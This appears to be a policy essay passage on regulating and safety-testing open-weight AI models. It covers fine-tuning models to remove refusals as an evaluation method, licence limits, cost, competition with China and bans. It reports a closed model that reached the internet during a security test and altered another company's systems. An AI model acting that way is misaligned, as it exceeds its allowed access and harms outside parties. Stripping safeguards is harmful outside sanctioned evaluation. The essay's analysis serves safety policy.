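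The exclusion followed a dispute about Chinese models. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions in response to claims that Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American models. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association campaigned for open models. MacCarthy thinks they won more than they needed, because stopping a ban was sensible but didn't require an exemption from safety reviews.

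Other parts of the government support open weights. Hedlin describes the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes them. CAISI also tests Chinese open-weight models, but its findings don't determine whether a developer may release one.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus mainly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for unexpected abilities. In more recent guidance, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a download, and state which uses are forbidden. Tse and colleagues cite the latest version, from September 2026.

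Forbidding a use in a licence has limited effect. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues say that restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Clear prohibitions may still influence companies that have a reputation to protect, and they may give hosting sites grounds for removing a model.

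Neither country's approach, as these sources describe it, clearly requires developers to find out how dangerous an open-weight model could become after fine-tuning. The EU's requirement to evaluate systemic risk comes closer, but its effect depends on whether evaluators modify the models they test.

### The same tests, extra tests or less testing for weaker models

MacCarthy wants the government to apply the same safety reviews to open and closed models. Much of the danger comes from ordinary use, and a developer's commercial decision to publish the weights doesn't reduce it. In one of MacCarthy's examples, Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, reached the internet during a security test because an outside tester had misconfigured it. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, and MacCarthy saw no reason to test it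 less. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October.

Holding open-weight models to the same requirements as closed models would be clearly better than exempting them, but identical tests could give open-weight models an unfair advantage if reviewers counted filters as safeguards when anyone with the weights can leave them out.

AISI recommends extra tests for open-weight models. In these tests, auditors with full access fine-tune the model to estimate the worst case. Casper and colleagues argue that without shared tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in ordinary evaluations. Hedlin expects open-weight models to need different rules.

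The tests should depend on what users can do to a model, because people can modify some closed models too, through a fine-tuning API. A provider that offers fine-tuning would test what customers could achieve with it, and a developer that publishes the weights would test unrestricted changes. Closed models that nobody outside the company can modify would need neither test for ordinary customers, though a developer worried about theft might want one.

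Other proposals would match the amount of testing to the danger. Tse and colleagues would ask only for simplified evaluations of models well below the frontier. Özcan and colleagues would make access depend on how convincingly a developer has shown that a model is safe. Mougán and colleagues apply proportionality, a principle of European law, to individual tests. They say a test should provide meaningful information about risk, be the least burdensome of the equally effective options, and impose a burden that is reasonable for what regulators learn from it. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists computing, development work and disruption among the burdens. Irregular sells AI security services, and its chief executive co-wrote the paper.

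Under these conditions, refusal tests are easy to run but provide poor evidence of severe risk. A short fine-tuning run to remove refusals, followed by tests of biology and hacking, would be worth the extra effort. The condition about burden is also a reason not to require every developer to repeat OpenAI's study, since removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the increase in gpt-oss's biology scores.

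To scale tests to capability, a developer has to know roughly how capable a model is before deciding how thoroughly to test it. Scores from the released version may make the model look too weak to need further tests if that version refuses requests or lacks good tools. An initial check should therefore use a version without refusals and with good tools. Developers could then reserve the expensive training for models that come near a threshold.

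The three approaches are largely compatible. A regulator could require a basic review of every capable model, add modification tests for models that users will be able to modify, and make both more demanding as capability rises. The harder disagreement is over what should happen when a model fails.

### Cost and competition

Testing requirements would burden small developers more than large ones. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because they give their weights away. A requirement that is easy for OpenAI or Amazon to meet could stop a start-up or a university from releasing a model. Casper and colleagues point out that companies also have little financial incentive to develop better safeguards for open weights.

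This objection is persuasive for small models, and it is a good reason to scale the tests to the size of the model. It is weaker for the models that cause most concern, because a company that can train a model with hundreds of billions of weights can afford to test it. Such a company may worry more about delay than expense. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Most estimates put open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones, so a similar delay for every release would widen that gap only slightly, though it could let a rival publish a comparable model first.

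Governments could also pay for some of the testing. Hedlin proposes that the US promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, to be paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. The safety standards would have to include tests after modification, or the government could end up paying for refusals that can be removed soon after release.

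NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that relying only on closed models is itself risky, because attackers can breach them and a few providers become single points of failure. NVIDIA wants protections to address real and demonstrated risks. It has a commercial interest in the widespread use of open models, since the people who run them often buy its chips, but the risk of depending on a few providers is real.

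Waiting for demonstrated harm is a reasonable rule for a product that a company can withdraw. Özcan and colleagues reply that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be dangerous when models improve so quickly. Test results can help narrow this disagreement, because a fine-tuned model that reliably carries out an attack in a realistic test demonstrates the danger to some degree before anyone is hurt.

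Competition with China is the other main objection. Hedlin argues that if the US abandoned open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread further and the risks would grow. Closed American models couldn't replace open ones, because many customers want to modify a model and keep their data on their own machines. This is a strong argument against a ban but a poor one against testing, and Hedlin doesn't use it to oppose testing. Hedlin also thinks an agreement with China would be easier to reach if American developers had frontier open-weight models, since both governments would be accepting limits on their own companies.

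MacCarthy goes further and would ban models that fail their reviews. Critics reply that copies spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop law-abiding companies while criminals would still have the weights. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. A ban could make a dangerous model as awkward to obtain as other illegal goods online.

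Such a ban would probably work against casual misuse, particularly for models too large to run at home. It would do little against a well-funded group that had already made a copy or that rented computers abroad. MacCarthy compares the problem to gun control, but unlike a gun, a model can be copied for free. A ban would be much more useful if reviewers found the danger before publication, while the developer still held the only copies. MacCarthy would allow Chinese models into the American market only if they passed the review. Moonshot or Z.ai would then have a commercial reason to submit a model early, although a developer with few American customers could publish its model anyway.
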